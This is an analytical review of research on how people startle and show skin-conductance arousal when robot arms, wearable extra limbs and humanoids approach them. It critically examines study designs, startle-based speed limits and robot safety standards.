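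The direction of the movement is reassuring because the hands move away from the person as straight arms swing down. Candini and colleagues found that skin conductance was lower when the stranger was withdrawing than when approaching. At 1.47 metres, the hands are also about 90 centimetres from the centre of the chair.

How abruptly the arms move may matter more. A hand 45 centimetres from the shoulder travels about 70 centimetres as the arm swings down through a right angle. The hand averages 1.4 metres per second if the swing takes half a second, more than three times the robot's walking speed, but only about 0.35 metres per second if it takes 2 seconds. In *Perceived Safety Assessment of Interactive Motions in Human–Soft Robot Interaction*, participants associated fast movements with sudden starts and abrupt stops, and said these made them feel alert, startled and uneasy.

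People can also flinch when someone repositions a robot that they otherwise accept. In *Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops* (Drolshagen, Pfingsthorn and colleagues, 2021), a robot arm handed small wooden sticks to ten workers. Five flinched while a researcher was moving the arm to its closest position, and three during the move to the next closest. Nobody flinched while the arm was moving by itself, and nobody showed fear or discomfort when working with it. Drolshagen and colleagues suggest that the workers distrusted the researcher more than the robot. Alternatively, the researcher's adjustments may have been harder to predict than the robot's slow, straight movement, which was the same every time.

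A robot that has to lower its arms during an approach should do so slowly, while it is still far away. It should also wait until the person is looking at it, because someone who glances up halfway through the movement would suddenly see its arms swinging.

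## Arousal when robotic limbs enter the space near the body

People can't back away from a robotic arm strapped to their own back as they could from a humanoid. In *SRL Proxemics*, Zhou, Takashita and colleagues (2026) had volunteers wear such arms and recorded their skin conductance as the arms moved around them. Skin conductance changes with sweating, which people have little control over, unlike pressing a button.

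### Wearing two extra arms

The device was a modified version of MetaLimbs, a backpack with two robotic arms, each with seven joints and a human-like hand. Such arms are called supernumerary robotic limbs, and they might one day brace parts for assembly workers or assist surgeons. In this study, a hidden operator moved the arms by hand, using a rod attached near the end of the limb. Software limited the arms' speed and reach, and soft pads covered the places most likely to touch the wearer.

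The 18 volunteers were 28 years old on average and were used to working with technology. In one task, they passed a plain white cup to and from the arms, sometimes across the body. In the other, they sorted 20 red and white packages alongside the arms, with a new package arriving every 3 to 5 seconds.

Every volunteer did both tasks in two control modes, in varying order. In the "high autonomy" mode, the operator followed a fixed script, gave no warning signals and ignored any flinches. In the other mode, the volunteers watched the arms move, criticised what they saw and made up their own rules, which the operator then followed. A person steered the arms in both modes, so the study compares a fixed script with the wearer's own rules rather than machine control with human control.

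### Different rules for different parts of the body

The volunteers' comments gave the researchers a map of where the arms could go:

| Part of the wearer's body | What people typically wanted | People who said so (of 18) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head and face | An arm's length of space | 17 |
| Hands and forearms | Close work allowed, even a brief touch | 15 |
| Elbow | No contact, because a touch could make them flinch | 14 |
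| Behind the back | An arm's length of space | 14 |
| Torso and waist | Brief, expected visits, to about a hand's width | 13 |
| Upper arm | About a fist's width of space | 10 |

The strict limit around the face fits the blink map, but the limit behind the back doesn't. This supports the earlier point that blinks are a poor measure of how much people care about what is behind them. Several people said a soft motor hum helped them keep track of an arm they couldn't see.

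The strict boundary at the elbow is surprising because no distance-based model would put one there while allowing contact with the forearm a few centimetres away. One volunteer said, "if you graze it, I'll flinch". But people were predicting their own reflexes, and the researchers did not test those predictions.

Thirteen volunteers showed little concern about the neck, yet the paper's final guidelines put it in the most protected zone, along with the face. The volunteers' reason was that nothing normally touches the neck during work, so a designer should probably follow the guidelines.

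Volunteers' reactions depended on how the arm moved as well as where it went. Many wanted it to pause at the edge of a sensitive area, move in and pause again. One found it startling when the robotic hand "pops straight up at my face", but not when the whole arm rose in an arc. Moving slowly didn't help on its own, and another volunteer said that "creeping makes me nervous". A planner that only reduced speed near the face could make some people more uneasy.

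### Arousal rose most when a limb came in

The researchers measured arousal with electrodes on the forearm. They divided each interaction into approach, handover, support and withdrawal phases. For each phase, they took the highest reading from 1 to 5 seconds after it began, corrected that reading for the level in the 5 seconds before, and rescaled the results into standard deviations.

Responses were strongest during the approach, with a median of 0.55, and did not differ reliably among the other three phases. The control mode affected responses only during the approach, when the median was 0.85 under the fixed script and 0.25 under people's own rules. The volunteers rated the arms as safer under their own rules (3.33 against 3.00 out of 5) but more intelligent under the script.

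Zhou and colleagues link the high arousal to abrupt or frontal approaches into sensitive areas. Their data can't confirm this, because they analysed skin conductance by phase, not by body part. The operator's written instructions for the fixed script were also to approach from the side wherever possible and keep well clear of the face.

The effect of control is also uncertain. People had watched the arms and tried out changes before the recordings under their own rules, so they may have been calmer simply because they had seen more of the movements. Varying the order of the modes doesn't remove this difference. The fixed script also included occasional deliberate delays and jerks, which could have raised arousal by themselves.

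Timing is also a problem, because responses to successive movements probably overlapped. Each measurement needed 5 quiet seconds beforehand and up to 5 afterwards, but in the sorting task a package arrived every 3 to 5 seconds. An arm's entry is plausibly the most arousing moment, and the difference between modes was large for such a small study. Repeating the study with longer gaps and equal practice in both modes would make both findings much more secure.

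### The stop button that nobody pressed

Participants could stop the arms at once by pressing a button within reach on the table, but nobody did so in any session. Several said afterwards that some approaches near the face had felt "too close" or "a bit scary", but they saw no need to stop the arms because the arms had never seemed out of control.

In the humanoid study by Gao and colleagues, pressing the button was the task and marked the limit of comfort. With the robotic arms, the button was an emergency control, and pressing it would have interrupted the experiment. The volunteers could also give the arms spoken commands, and their hands were often busy.

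None of the 18 people pressed the stop button, but the true share who would press it could still be as high as about 15%. More importantly, people did not press it even when an approach scared them, so a planner trained only on stop presses would have treated all of these approaches as acceptable.

The study may also have missed the strongest reactions, because it excluded unexpected touches, which are likely to startle people. If the operator slipped and an arm touched someone unexpectedly, the researchers stopped the trial, ran it again and analysed only the repeat. This was a sensible way to keep the two modes comparable.

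### Reading a skin conductance response

A skin conductance response usually starts 1 to 5 seconds after its trigger. In *Electrodermal Activity (EDA) Morphologies and Prediction of Engagement*, the average delay after a video began was about 2 to 4 seconds, depending on the video. Liu and Ning (2026) report in *Electrodermal Activity (EDA) for Stress Detection* that the response then takes 1 to 3 seconds to peak and 2 to 10 seconds to fall halfway back.

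A robotic hand that starts half a metre from someone's face and moves towards it at 25 centimetres per second arrives in 2 seconds, at about the time their skin conductance begins to rise. If the start of the movement had startled them, the startle would already be over by then.

A skin conductance response doesn't show what caused it either. People produce one to three responses a minute for no apparent reason, according to *Electrodermal Activity Is Sensitive to Sleep Deprivation*. If these occur at random, the chance that one begins in any given 4-second window is between 6% and 18%. A joke, a cough in the next room or muscular effort can also produce one. Rubagotti and colleagues note that muscle contraction makes skin conductance hard to use when people work physically with a robot. Muscle contraction probably doesn't explain the main result with the extra arms, because people presumably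 used their muscles at least as much during the handovers as during the approaches.

A person with a flat arousal reading isn't necessarily calm. In *Stimulation of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, a study of learned fear, between 64% and 70% of trials produced no detectable response. A robot's sudden lurch should be more arousing than most laboratory signals, so it would probably produce a detectable response more often, but some people hardly respond to anything.

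Arousal and startle also don't always change together. *Fear conditioning of SCR but not the startle reflex requires conscious discrimination* reports that, after conditioning, people's skin conductance differed between a threatening signal and a safe one only if they were aware of the difference. Conditioning of their startle reflex did not depend on that awareness. If the same happens with robots, someone could come to startle more at a motor sound that precedes a jolt without noticing the connection or showing any change in skin conductance.

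Skin conductance is also difficult to compare between people. Resting levels range from about 2 to 20 microsiemens and tend to be lower in older people. Some people stop responding after a few repetitions, while others keep responding. Rescaling each person's readings corrects for much of this variation in a laboratory, but it requires earlier recordings of that person, which a robot in the street won't have.

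### An avatar that walks up and stands there

The delay can also change what an experiment appears to show. Nierula, Lafci and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Physiological Responses to Proxemic and Facial Threats in Virtual Avatar Interactions*, had people in virtual reality stop an approaching avatar at a comfortable distance, which averaged 147 centimetres. In the main trials, the avatar stood 8 metres away for 5 seconds, walked up at 1.2 metres per second and stood still for another 5 seconds. It stopped either outside the person's chosen distance or at about a third of it.

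While the avatar stood still, skin conductance responses averaged 3.30 standard deviations when it was inside the person's space and 1.98 when it was outside. During the walk, responses did not differ reliably between the two kinds of trial. Nierula and colleagues conclude that having someone stand too close is more arousing than the approach.

But the delay could explain the result just as well. The average boundary was 147 centimetres from the person, and the avatar stopped at about 45. At 1.2 metres per second, it covered the distance between those points in about 0.85 seconds. A response to the crossing would therefore have appeared after the avatar had stopped, and the researchers would have counted it as a response to the avatar standing still.

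This may also resolve an apparent conflict with the extra-limb study, in which the approach was the most arousing phase. Zhou and colleagues counted any peak up to 5 seconds after the start of an approach as part of the approach, whatever the arm was doing by then. An experiment could separate the two explanations by having the avatar withdraw immediately in half the trials. If the responses were just as large in those trials, the entry would be responsible, whereas smaller responses would mean that staying close matters too.

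The averages come from only 12 people, because the researchers excluded four others who showed no response in at least one condition. The researchers also told everyone to stand still, so the study could not measure how people would normally move, which is one of the most important reactions for a robot to predict. Angry faces made people more uncomfortable but did not increase their skin conductance responses, so a robot relying on this signal could miss some of the effect of its appearance.

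### Earlier experiments with robot arms

In papers published between 2005 and 2007, Dana Kulić and Elizabeth Croft tried to estimate people's reactions to a moving robot arm from bodily signals. They recorded heart rate, sweating and the activity of the muscle that lowers the eyebrows, and compared an ordinary motion planner with one that also minimised the force of a possible collision. According to a summary by Rubagotti and colleagues, faster movement raised arousal, and people felt less anxious and surprised with the safer planner, especially at high speed.

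Their first estimator, built from hand-written rules, could recognise medium and high arousal but not whether a feeling was pleasant. In *Affective state estimation for human-robot interaction* (2007), they used data from 36 people to build a hidden Markov model, which uses a series of measurements to infer a changing state that can't be observed directly. The model ran in real time, and versions fitted to individual users could also estimate pleasantness. But the researchers could interpret the readings only when they knew whether the person was attending to the robot, because something else in the room could have caused the response.

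In 2010, Arai and colleagues took similar measurements, recording skin conductance and ratings of fear and surprise as they varied an industrial robot's distance and speed. They recommended that the robot stay at least 2 metres away and move no faster than 0.5 metres per second. Warning people before it moved also reduced the strain. An earlier paper from the same laboratory, *Assessment of Mental Stress on Human Operators Induced by the Assembly Support* (Kato and Arai, 2009), had found more stress when a robot approached faster or came closer. It also found that adding spoken guidance and a light pointer to written instructions raised stress, so giving people more information doesn't always calm them.

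The 2-metre advice is sensible for a large industrial arm that doesn't need to come closer. It would rule out most service robots, including the wheeled one that people let come within 57 centimetres on average, and it can't apply to an arm worn on the back.

In *Human Stress Response and Perceived Safety during Encounters with Quadruped Robots*, Gupta, Shin and Norman (2024) used wearable sensors to record heart activity and skin conductance in people sharing a space with two four-legged robots that moved autonomously. Stress was higher during the encounters than at rest, and higher with multiple robots than with one.

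### Teaching a classifier to tell startle from surprise

The cockpit-game study by Sharma and colleagues, with 17 startled and 17 surprised players, is the most direct attempt to recognise startle and surprise automatically. The researchers summarised each of the four bodily signals with simple statistics, such as its average, spread and number of peaks. They trained a separate classifier on each signal and took the majority vote. Using support vector machines, which look for the boundary that best separates two groups, they reached the 85.7% accuracy reported earlier.

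Skin conductance alone distinguished startle from the calm period beforehand about 87% of the time using only 3 seconds of data, and combining all four signals raised this to just 88.8%. When the classifier had to distinguish between startle, surprise and calm, the best accuracy fell to 74.9%, compared with 33% for guessing.

These scores are probably too high. The researchers tried three types of classifier, four lengths of recording and six ways of using the signals, or 72 combinations for each comparison. With so few recordings, the best of 72 will often look good partly by luck. They also cut the recordings around events whose timing they already knew. A robot would have to search a continuous signal for a startle that might not be there.

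*Understanding the Impact of Unexpected Cobot Movements on Human Stress Levels* (Shilon, Shevtsov and colleagues, 2024) studied stress responses to a cobot, a robot arm designed to work beside people. The arm wrote sentences on paper and occasionally stopped, returned to its starting position or moved suddenly towards the person watching. The only two participants had also programmed the experiment and designed three of the five surprises.

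Nine of the 166 segments of data contained a surprise, and the heart recordings were unusable. Every support vector machine classified every segment as "no surprise", which would be correct for 95% of the whole dataset but detects no surprises. One other model detected both surprises in the test session, with two false alarms, but missed both when the training data included the second person. Shilon and colleagues say they could not test their hypothesis.

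Some of the peaks in skin conductance came well before or after the robot's surprising movements. The researchers suspect distraction or badly aligned recordings. The normal delay in the skin conductance response could also explain some of the late peaks, but not the early ones. If it does, the method would have labelled genuine responses as uneventful.

### Braking, backing off and learning afterwards

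Six of the 18 people who wore the extra arms suggested that the arms should retreat when the wearer's arousal suddenly rose. Zhou and colleagues did not test this idea. It would not work as an emergency stop, because the arm would finish its approach before the arousal signal arrived. Muscle sensors would be faster, and the backpack's straps, which already cross the shoulders, could perhaps carry electrodes that detect a startle within about a tenth of a second.

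False alarms would be a nuisance even for a slower response. Suppose that one approach in 50 really alarms the wearer, and that the sensor detects 90% of those but also reacts to 10% of the approaches that don't. It would raise a correct alarm in 1.8% of approaches and a false one in 9.8%, so only about one alarm in six would be real. An arm that kept pulling back while someone was reaching for a cup could itself surprise them.

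Live control looks more promising when the robot adjusts over minutes. Renz, Dargahi Nobari and colleagues (2024), in *Does it Feel Safer?*, describe an earlier system that adjusted a robot's production pace to the worker's stress and performance. *Exploring psychophysiological methods for human-robot collaboration in construction* (2025) cites robots that slow down when a worker's mental load is high. For such adjustments, a delay of a few seconds hardly matters and a mistake does little harm. Renz and colleagues tried to predict stress from recordings lasting 10 to 150 seconds, but they labelled all the data from each trial with a single questionnaire score, so their models could not identify which movement had caused the stress.

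Any such system would need data from the setting where it will work. Liu and Ning tested stress detectors on people absent from the training data, using a score on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best detector averaged about 0.44. One model scored 0.22 when trained only on other experiments, but 0.41 after further training on other people in the same experiment. Cleaning up the signal may not help much. *Artifact removal improves electrodermal waveforms but not downstream classification* (2026) found that removing disturbances from recordings of people balancing in virtual reality made the curves look better but did not improve classification.

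Skin conductance is better suited to learning after each approach is over. A robot can store the path, speed and timing of each approach and match them with the responses that follow seconds later. Averaging over many approaches removes much of the random variation that makes a single reading unreliable. A wearable arm could record the same person every day, and its planner could gradually choose the paths that aroused them least more often. The approaches would need to be about 15 to 20 seconds apart so that one response could fade before the next began.

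Even then, the planner would need muscle recordings or video to detect flinches. Zhou and colleagues filmed their sessions, so someone could still count the flinches in the footage.

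## A speed limit built from observed startle reactions

*Expectable Motion Unit* (2021), by Robin Jeanne Kirschner and colleagues in Munich, describes software that slows a robot arm as it nears a person. The researchers counted people's startle reactions on film and used the counts to set its speed limit. The software is meant to keep involuntary motion below a frequency that the designer chooses, which the researchers set at 15% of approaches.

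A designer can work out a safe speed for a robot by estimating how badly it would hurt someone it hit, but the injury also depends on how fast the person is moving. The energy available in a collision grows with the square of the speed at which the two bodies meet. If an arm is moving at 0.25 metres per second and a startle throws the person's head towards it at 1 metre per second, they meet at 1.25 metres per second, and the energy is 25 times what it would be if the head were still. That head speed is only illustrative, but the startle reflex does carry the head down and forward, which is towards a robot approaching from the front.

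### A quiz interrupted by a robot arm

The speed limit is based on an experiment with 29 people, who answered a quiz on a tablet while a robot arm repeatedly approached them. Each approach ended between 0 and 25 centimetres from the person. The arm moved either slowly, at 0.25 metres per second, or fast, at 0.55 to 1 metre per second. At the top speed, it would cover 25 centimetres in a quarter of a second, compared with one second at the slow speed.

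This is a better test of startle than the stop-the-robot experiments because people were focused on the tablet quiz, much as a worker would be focused on an assembly task. But the participants still knew they were in a robot experiment, and after one approach they knew roughly what the arm would do.

### Finding a startle on video

Two coders checked the recordings for a set of signs of startle and surprise, including a relieved smile after the approach.

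The smile of relief is a good signal to use because it lasts longer than the initial startle, is easier to see, and suggests that the person had been alarmed a moment before. The first burst of a startle ends within about 400 milliseconds, which is 12 frames of video at 30 frames a second, and a blink may fill only three or four. Blinks are also ambiguous. An adult at rest blinks about 15 times a minute, so an ordinary blink would begin by chance in about one in eight half-second windows.

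A smile can also be misread, because people smile when a robot amuses them or when they have just got a quiz question right. The startle grimace that Graziano describes, with bunched cheeks and bared teeth, can look like a smile, although it comes much sooner. If a person sat still while the arm approached and then smiled with relief, the coders could count a harmless reaction in which no part of the body had moved towards the robot. The counts therefore measure how often the arm startled or surprised people, and only some of those reactions would have involved a hazardous movement.

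Video also misses some startle reactions, because a neck muscle can contract without visibly moving the head and a loose jumper can hide raised shoulders. So the counts may underestimate how often people startle and overestimate how often they move dangerously.

The researchers checked how well their two coders agreed, which is harder to judge than it sounds when reactions are rare. Suppose that each coder marks 10% of the approaches at random. They will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, without having recognised anything. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

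κ = (*p*o − *p*e) / (1 − *p*e)

where *p*o is the share of cases on which the coders agree and *p*e is the share expected by chance. Two coders who agree on 91% of approaches would sound reliable, but with *p*e at 82% their kappa is only 0.5, halfway between guessing and perfect agreement.

Coders can agree and still be wrong, since both could overlook the same small startles. Recording muscle activity at the same time would help show whether they had. *Comparison of video- and EMG-based evaluations* describes a study of this kind, though not with robots. It compared video scores with electrical recordings from muscles in 31 children aged four to seven, who watched clips meant to make them happy or afraid. A similar check with a robot arm would need only a few electrodes on the eyelid and neck.

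### From reactions to a speed limit

The next step was to tabulate the share of approaches in which the coders saw a reaction, for each combination of distance and speed. For each distance, the designer can then find the fastest speed at which that share stays at or below 15%. Joining these speeds across distances gives a curve, *v*startle(*d*), the highest speed the model allows when the robot is a distance *d* from the person.

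As an invented example of one point on the curve, suppose that at 10 centimetres the arm set off a reaction in 21% of approaches at 0.25 metres per second, and that a stationary arm sets off none. A straight line between these two values crosses 15% at about 0.18 metres per second, which would be the speed limit at 10 centimetres.

Such a curve is unreliable when it is based on few observations. If each of the 29 people had contributed one approach to a cell, four reactions would put that cell under the threshold (13.8%) and five would put it over (17.2%). The robot's speed limit could therefore depend on whether one ambiguous smile was counted as a reaction.

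The controller then compares three speeds and uses the smallest:

*v* = min(*v*desired, *v*injury, *v*startle(*d*))

Here *v*desired is the speed the task requires and *v*injury is the fastest speed at which a collision would not injure the person. Suppose the task requires 0.8 metres per second and the injury limit is 0.3. The arm moves at 0.3 until it is 18 centimetres away, where the startle limit drops below the injury limit. At 10 centimetres, the arm has slowed to 0.18. If the task required only 0.1 metres per second, neither limit would slow the arm until it was about 5 centimetres away.

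The rule is simple enough to run continuously, and it can only slow the robot down. A mistake in the startle curve might make the arm annoyingly slow or fail to prevent a startle, but it can't make the arm exceed its injury limit. This is a good reason to add a doubtful psychological model as an extra speed cap rather than replace the physical limit with it.

### About six-tenths of a second

When the researchers tested the limit, the speeds they used fitted a straight line:

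*v* = 0.03 + 1.5*d*

with *d* in metres and *v* in metres per second. Each speed on the line implies a nominal time to contact, which assumes that the robot keeps to that speed.

| Distance | Speed on the line | Nominal time to contact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 cm | 0.03 m/s | – |
| 5 cm | 0.105 m/s | 0.48 s |
| 10 cm | 0.18 m/s | 0.56 s |
| 15 cm | 0.255 m/s | 0.59 s |
| 20 cm | 0.33 m/s | 0.61 s |
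| 25 cm | 0.405 m/s | 0.62 s |

The time to contact hardly changes from 10 to 25 centimetres, and it can't exceed 1/1.5, or 0.67 seconds, however far the line extends. The speed limit is therefore close to a much simpler rule of staying at least about 0.6 seconds from contact. Jafari and colleagues arrived at a threshold of 0.7 seconds by studying pedestrians in a corridor, although it predicted comfort badly. The match may be a coincidence, since one experiment measured startle at a desk and the other measured the comfort of people walking.

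A robot that follows the limit takes 1.7 seconds to approach from 25 centimetres, compared with the nominal 1 second at a steady 0.25 metres per second, because it keeps slowing down. It takes (1/1.5) × ln(0.405/0.105), or 0.9 seconds, to get from 25 centimetres to 5, and another 0.8 seconds to cover the last 5 centimetres. The extra 0.7 seconds would matter little for an arm that delivers one part a minute, but it might be too long for a fast packing line.

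The braking is gentle, about 0.6 metres per second squared when the arm is 25 centimetres away and less after that. With the reaction delay and braking from the earlier stopping example, an arm moving at the speed limit for 10 centimetres could stop within about 2 centimetres after detecting a flinch. So the rule makes a startle less likely and also limits the harm if one happens.

However, much of the curve is extrapolated. Below about 15 centimetres, the limit is lower than 0.25 metres per second, the slowest speed tested in the 29-person experiment, and at the closest point it is about an eighth of that speed. The researchers could tell from the data that 0.25 metres per second was too fast at these distances, but not how much slower the robot would need to move.

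The rule also depends only on distance and speed, not on any other feature of the movement. A robot at rest 10 centimetres from someone's hand may move at up to 0.18 metres per second, whether it builds up to that speed over a second or reaches it in a jerk. The jerk is more likely to startle someone, so it would be sensible to limit acceleration too.

### Eleven people and a 15% target

In the validation experiment, the arm approached 11 people under the new limit. Beyond 10 centimetres, the coders saw reactions in 0 to 5% of approaches, well below the target. At the closest point, they saw reactions in 25 to 50%, even though the arm moved at only 0.03 metres per second.

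*Expectable Motion Unit* does not state how many approaches each percentage is based on, which a reader needs to know to judge the target. There were probably about 21 approaches at 5 centimetres, or roughly two per person, because one reaction at that distance changed the rate by about 5 percentage points. If the other distances had the same number, the difference between a rate of 5% and 0% is one reaction.

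With so few approaches, the true rate could be much higher than the observed one. Repeated approaches to the same person also provide less information than approaches to different people, because someone who ignores the arm once will probably ignore it again. In the extreme case, the second approach to each person adds no information, and the sample is effectively 11 people. The table gives the upper limit at 95% confidence, first counting every approach as independent and then counting only people.

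| Reactions seen at one distance | Upper limit, counting 21 approaches | Upper limit, counting 11 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 13% | 24% |
| 1 | 21% | 36% |

A distance would meet the 15% target with confidence only if it had no reactions and the approaches were independent. Pooling the distances helps somewhat. If three distances each had one reaction in 21 approaches, the total would be 3 in 63 and the upper confidence limit about 12%. The speed limit probably keeps reactions under 15% beyond 10 centimetres, at least for people like the 11 participants, but the experiment was too small to show this for each distance.

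The high rate at the closest point is just as uncertain. A rate of exactly 25% isn't possible with 11 or 21 approaches, so the number there was probably different. With 20 approaches, a rate of 50% would mean 10 reactions and a true rate between 27% and 73%, which would clearly miss the target. A rate of 25% would be compatible with a true rate between 9% and 49%. With only four approaches, neither figure would be much use.

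Still, a failure at this distance would fit both the blink studies and one wearer's complaint about the extra arms creeping. The arm is already creeping at 3 centimetres per second, and slowing it further would only keep it near the person for longer. If the problem is the distance itself, no speed limit will solve it, and the better fix is to keep the arm at least a few centimetres away unless the person reaches for it.

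A robot that makes 200 approaches in a shift could meet the 15% target and still startle or surprise people 30 times. Most of those reactions would presumably be harmless, and they should become rarer as people get used to the arm. But the designer has to decide what rate is tolerable, and that rate should depend on what the robot is carrying. It can be higher for an empty padded hand than for one holding a screwdriver.

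### The approach the model leaves out

The arm's first approach to each participant drew the most reactions, because the participant didn't yet know what the arm would do. The researchers left these first approaches out of the model.

There is a reasonable case for excluding each person's first approach. Physiologists have long seen an unusually large startle on the first trial of an experiment, and they often set that trial aside. Each person has only one first approach, at one distance and one speed, so mixing it with the others would make that combination look more alarming than it was. The curve would then show the effects of speed and distance less accurately.

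But the 15% now applies only to someone who has already seen the arm approach and can expect it to do so again. A factory worker reaches that point within minutes, but a visitor may never reach it. A robot that serves customers will make a large share of its approaches to people it has never approached before, who are the most likely to jump and for whom the model is weakest.

A later study from Munich, *Influence of robot motion and human factors on users' perceived safety* (Nertinger, Kirschner and colleagues, 2023), found a strong habituation effect and concluded that a robot should move "highly" defensively during its first interaction with lay users. Reactions also fade in virtual reality when a robot is easy to predict. Rocking Robots' *Unpredictable robot movements lead to human discomfort* reports an experiment in which people walked down a virtual corridor as a robot came towards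 them on a straight, continuous path. Their skin conductance responses and self-rated arousal fell over repeated encounters. The robot's direction of approach made no measurable difference.

How much slower a first approach should be is an open question. Filling a table of six distances and two speeds with 29 first approaches per cell would take 348 people. Researchers would need far fewer to test one cautious setting on strangers, such as 0.1 metres per second and no closer than 25 centimetres. If 19 people in a row showed no reaction, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true reaction rate was below 15%. If one person reacted, they would need 30 people in total, with no further reactions, to be as confident.

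Until someone runs that experiment, a robot could treat each person as new for the first several slow approaches, then relax its speed limit towards the published curve. The robot would need to recognise people, or at least track them while they stay in view. A robot that can't do either should keep the stricter limit for everybody.

### Training people instead of slowing the robot

If familiarity reduces startle, an employer might prefer to train the workers and keep the robot fast. Kirschner, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Involuntary Motion in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested this idea with 21 people. A robot approached each person from the front six times while the researchers looked for signs of startle and surprise. After a hands-on introduction to the robot, the participants went through the six approaches again. The researchers compared the two rounds and called the results promising.

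Every participant had already sat through six approaches before the training began, so their reactions would probably have declined in the second round even without it. Because the study had no untrained group, it can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of repetition.

*The influence of an interactive user training on perceived safety in HRI* (2023) compared 16 people who had 30 minutes of interactive training with 14 who had no training with the robot. The training had no significant effect on how safe people felt, but habituation had an effect. This suggests that repetition accounts for at least part of the earlier improvement.

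It doesn't rule out a benefit from training. With groups of 16 and 14, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is very large, about one standard deviation. The researchers also measured perceived safety, not startle. Training might teach people where the arm will go, and so make its movements less surprising, without changing how safe they say they feel. The researchers also examined whether eye movements (how often and how long people fixated on something) could serve as an objective measure of perceived safety.

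For now, the cheapest way to train new workers may be to let them get used to the robot. A worker could spend the first 15 minutes on some other task while the arm approached, slowly at first and then gradually faster. Familiarity with the arm's movements might not carry over to a different robot, or to a sudden noise from the same one. This training also can't help with passers-by, because nobody can train them in advance.

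### Age, sex and other differences

A speed limit based on averages would be unsafe if some groups of people startled far more than others. Nertinger and colleagues looked for such differences among 29 people tested without the speed limit and 15 tested with it. They found that sociodemographic factors had no significant influence, and took this to suggest that the method would generalise.

That conclusion is too strong for a sample of 29 people. An experiment of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, which would be a large effect for something like age. It would usually miss a correlation of 0.2 or 0.3, and even a modest difference could matter if frail people reacted more.

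An experiment with a different kind of robot, the service robot Care-O-bot 3, gives some support to a rule that ties speed to distance. *The Influence of Demographic Variation on the Perception of Industrial Robot Movements* (2024) lists the experiment, in which the robot approached 30 people aged 20 to 75 at 0.25 to 0.75 metres per second. People wanted more distance from a faster robot. Age and gender had no effect. But the experiment measured the distances people accepted, so it is only indirect evidence about startle.

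Nertinger and colleagues also report that the speed limit reduced the influence of the robot's motion on perceived safety. The method should do this, but the reduction is partly automatic. A controller that allows only slow movement at close range removes the fast, close approaches that would have felt least safe, which leaves less variation for people to respond to. The smaller group of 15 would also have made any remaining influence harder to detect.

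All of these follow-ups come from the Munich researchers. No other laboratory appears to have repeated the original experiment, with its quiz, coded video and grid of speeds and distances. The curve depends on what two coders recognised as a startle, so repeating the experiment with new coders would be especially valuable.

### Arm speed in virtual reality

The largest recent experiment on arm speed and surprise took place in virtual reality at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. Haney, Ammons and Choi (2025), in *Effects of robot arm design and movement speed during human-robot interaction*, asked 56 adults who had worked in manufacturing or warehouses to stand at a table opposite a virtual arm. Projectors displayed images on the walls and floor, and special glasses made the arm look solid. Each person moved five blue objects to a tray while the arm moved five red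 ones, with the objects laid out so that their paths crossed.

Each participant completed 27 trials, one for each combination of three arm sizes, three speeds and three levels of joint flexibility. After each trial, they rated their surprise and fear from 1 ("never") to 6 ("very much").

| Speed of the arm's joints | Average surprise | Average fear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 degrees per second | 1.19 | 1.18 |
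| 120 degrees per second | 1.37 | 1.33 |
| 180 degrees per second | 1.65 | 1.67 |

Both ratings rose with every increase in speed but stayed near the bottom of the scale. They also fell over the 27 trials, another sign of habituation. The participants knew that a virtual arm couldn't touch them, so a real one might well have produced higher ratings.

Earlier experiments cited by Haney and colleagues had mixed results on the effects of robot speed. In one, faster robots raised fear, surprise and mental workload. In another, which used a product assembly task, speed had no effect on perceived safety or workload, although people felt slightly less comfortable with faster robots. Differences in the tasks and speed ranges could explain much of the discrepancy.

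The speeds are hard to compare with the Munich limit because degrees per second measure how fast a joint turns, not how fast the hand travels. If only the base joint turned and the arm was fully stretched, the hand of the smallest robot (0.5-metre reach) would move at about 0.5 metres per second at the lowest setting, and the hand of the largest (1.3-metre reach) would move at about 4.1 metres per second at the highest. A rule for preventing startle should therefore limit the speed of whichever part is approaching the person.

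The arm's speed had no measurable effect on how fast people moved their own hands or how long they took to finish. People may still have flinched at a fast arm, because the experiment could not have detected a flinch from these measures. Each trial took about 16 seconds, and people spent about half of that waiting between reaches, so they were moving for about 8 seconds. A hand that jerked for a tenth of a second at half a metre per second above its normal speed would travel an extra 5 centimetres. Over 8 seconds, this would raise the average speed by 0.006 metres per second, which is less than half the average's standard error of 0.013.

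The researchers used motion capture, so their recordings may still contain such jerks. The hand's peak acceleration in the half-second after the robot arm came near it would be a much better measure than average speed. A computer could also apply the same threshold to every trial, which would avoid a judgement that the Munich coders had to make.

People moved their hands faster when the virtual arm was larger, at 0.58 metres per second compared with 0.52 for the smallest. Haney and colleagues suggest that people may have hurried to keep out of its way. This would be a deliberate adjustment rather than a startle, but it affects safety in a similar way because a faster hand hits harder. A robot that predicts only involuntary motion would not account for it.

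### Beyond the last 25 centimetres

The Munich experiment covered a seated person and an arm no more than 25 centimetres away at the end of its approach. Its data don't support extending the formula to a humanoid in the street, because a 35-kilogram machine walking towards someone at 2 metres per second looks very different from an arm reaching across a desk. If extended, the formula would give 0.78 metres per second, a slow walk, at half a metre. At 1.3 metres it would give 2 metres per second, the top speed of a G1, so the rule would never slow the robot when it was farther away than that.

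Measuring a new curve for walking robots would help with those that approach people too fast, but not with one that stands still behind someone, as happened in Macau.

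## What robot safety standards assume about human movement

The startle-based speed limit is still a laboratory method. Companies that install robots beside workers instead follow safety standards, which contain assumptions about how people move. The most detailed is ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), a technical specification known as ISO/TS 15066. In one of its methods, speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops to keep a minimum distance from people. Another, power and force limiting, lets the robot touch people but limits how hard. In 2025, new editions of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, incorporated the specification's requirements for work beside people.

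### One line on reflexes

The 2016 specification includes "possible reflex behaviour of operator to operation of the robot system" in its list of factors that designers must consider. Another line covers stress, fatigue and lack of concentration. A designer who follows the specification therefore has to consider startle.

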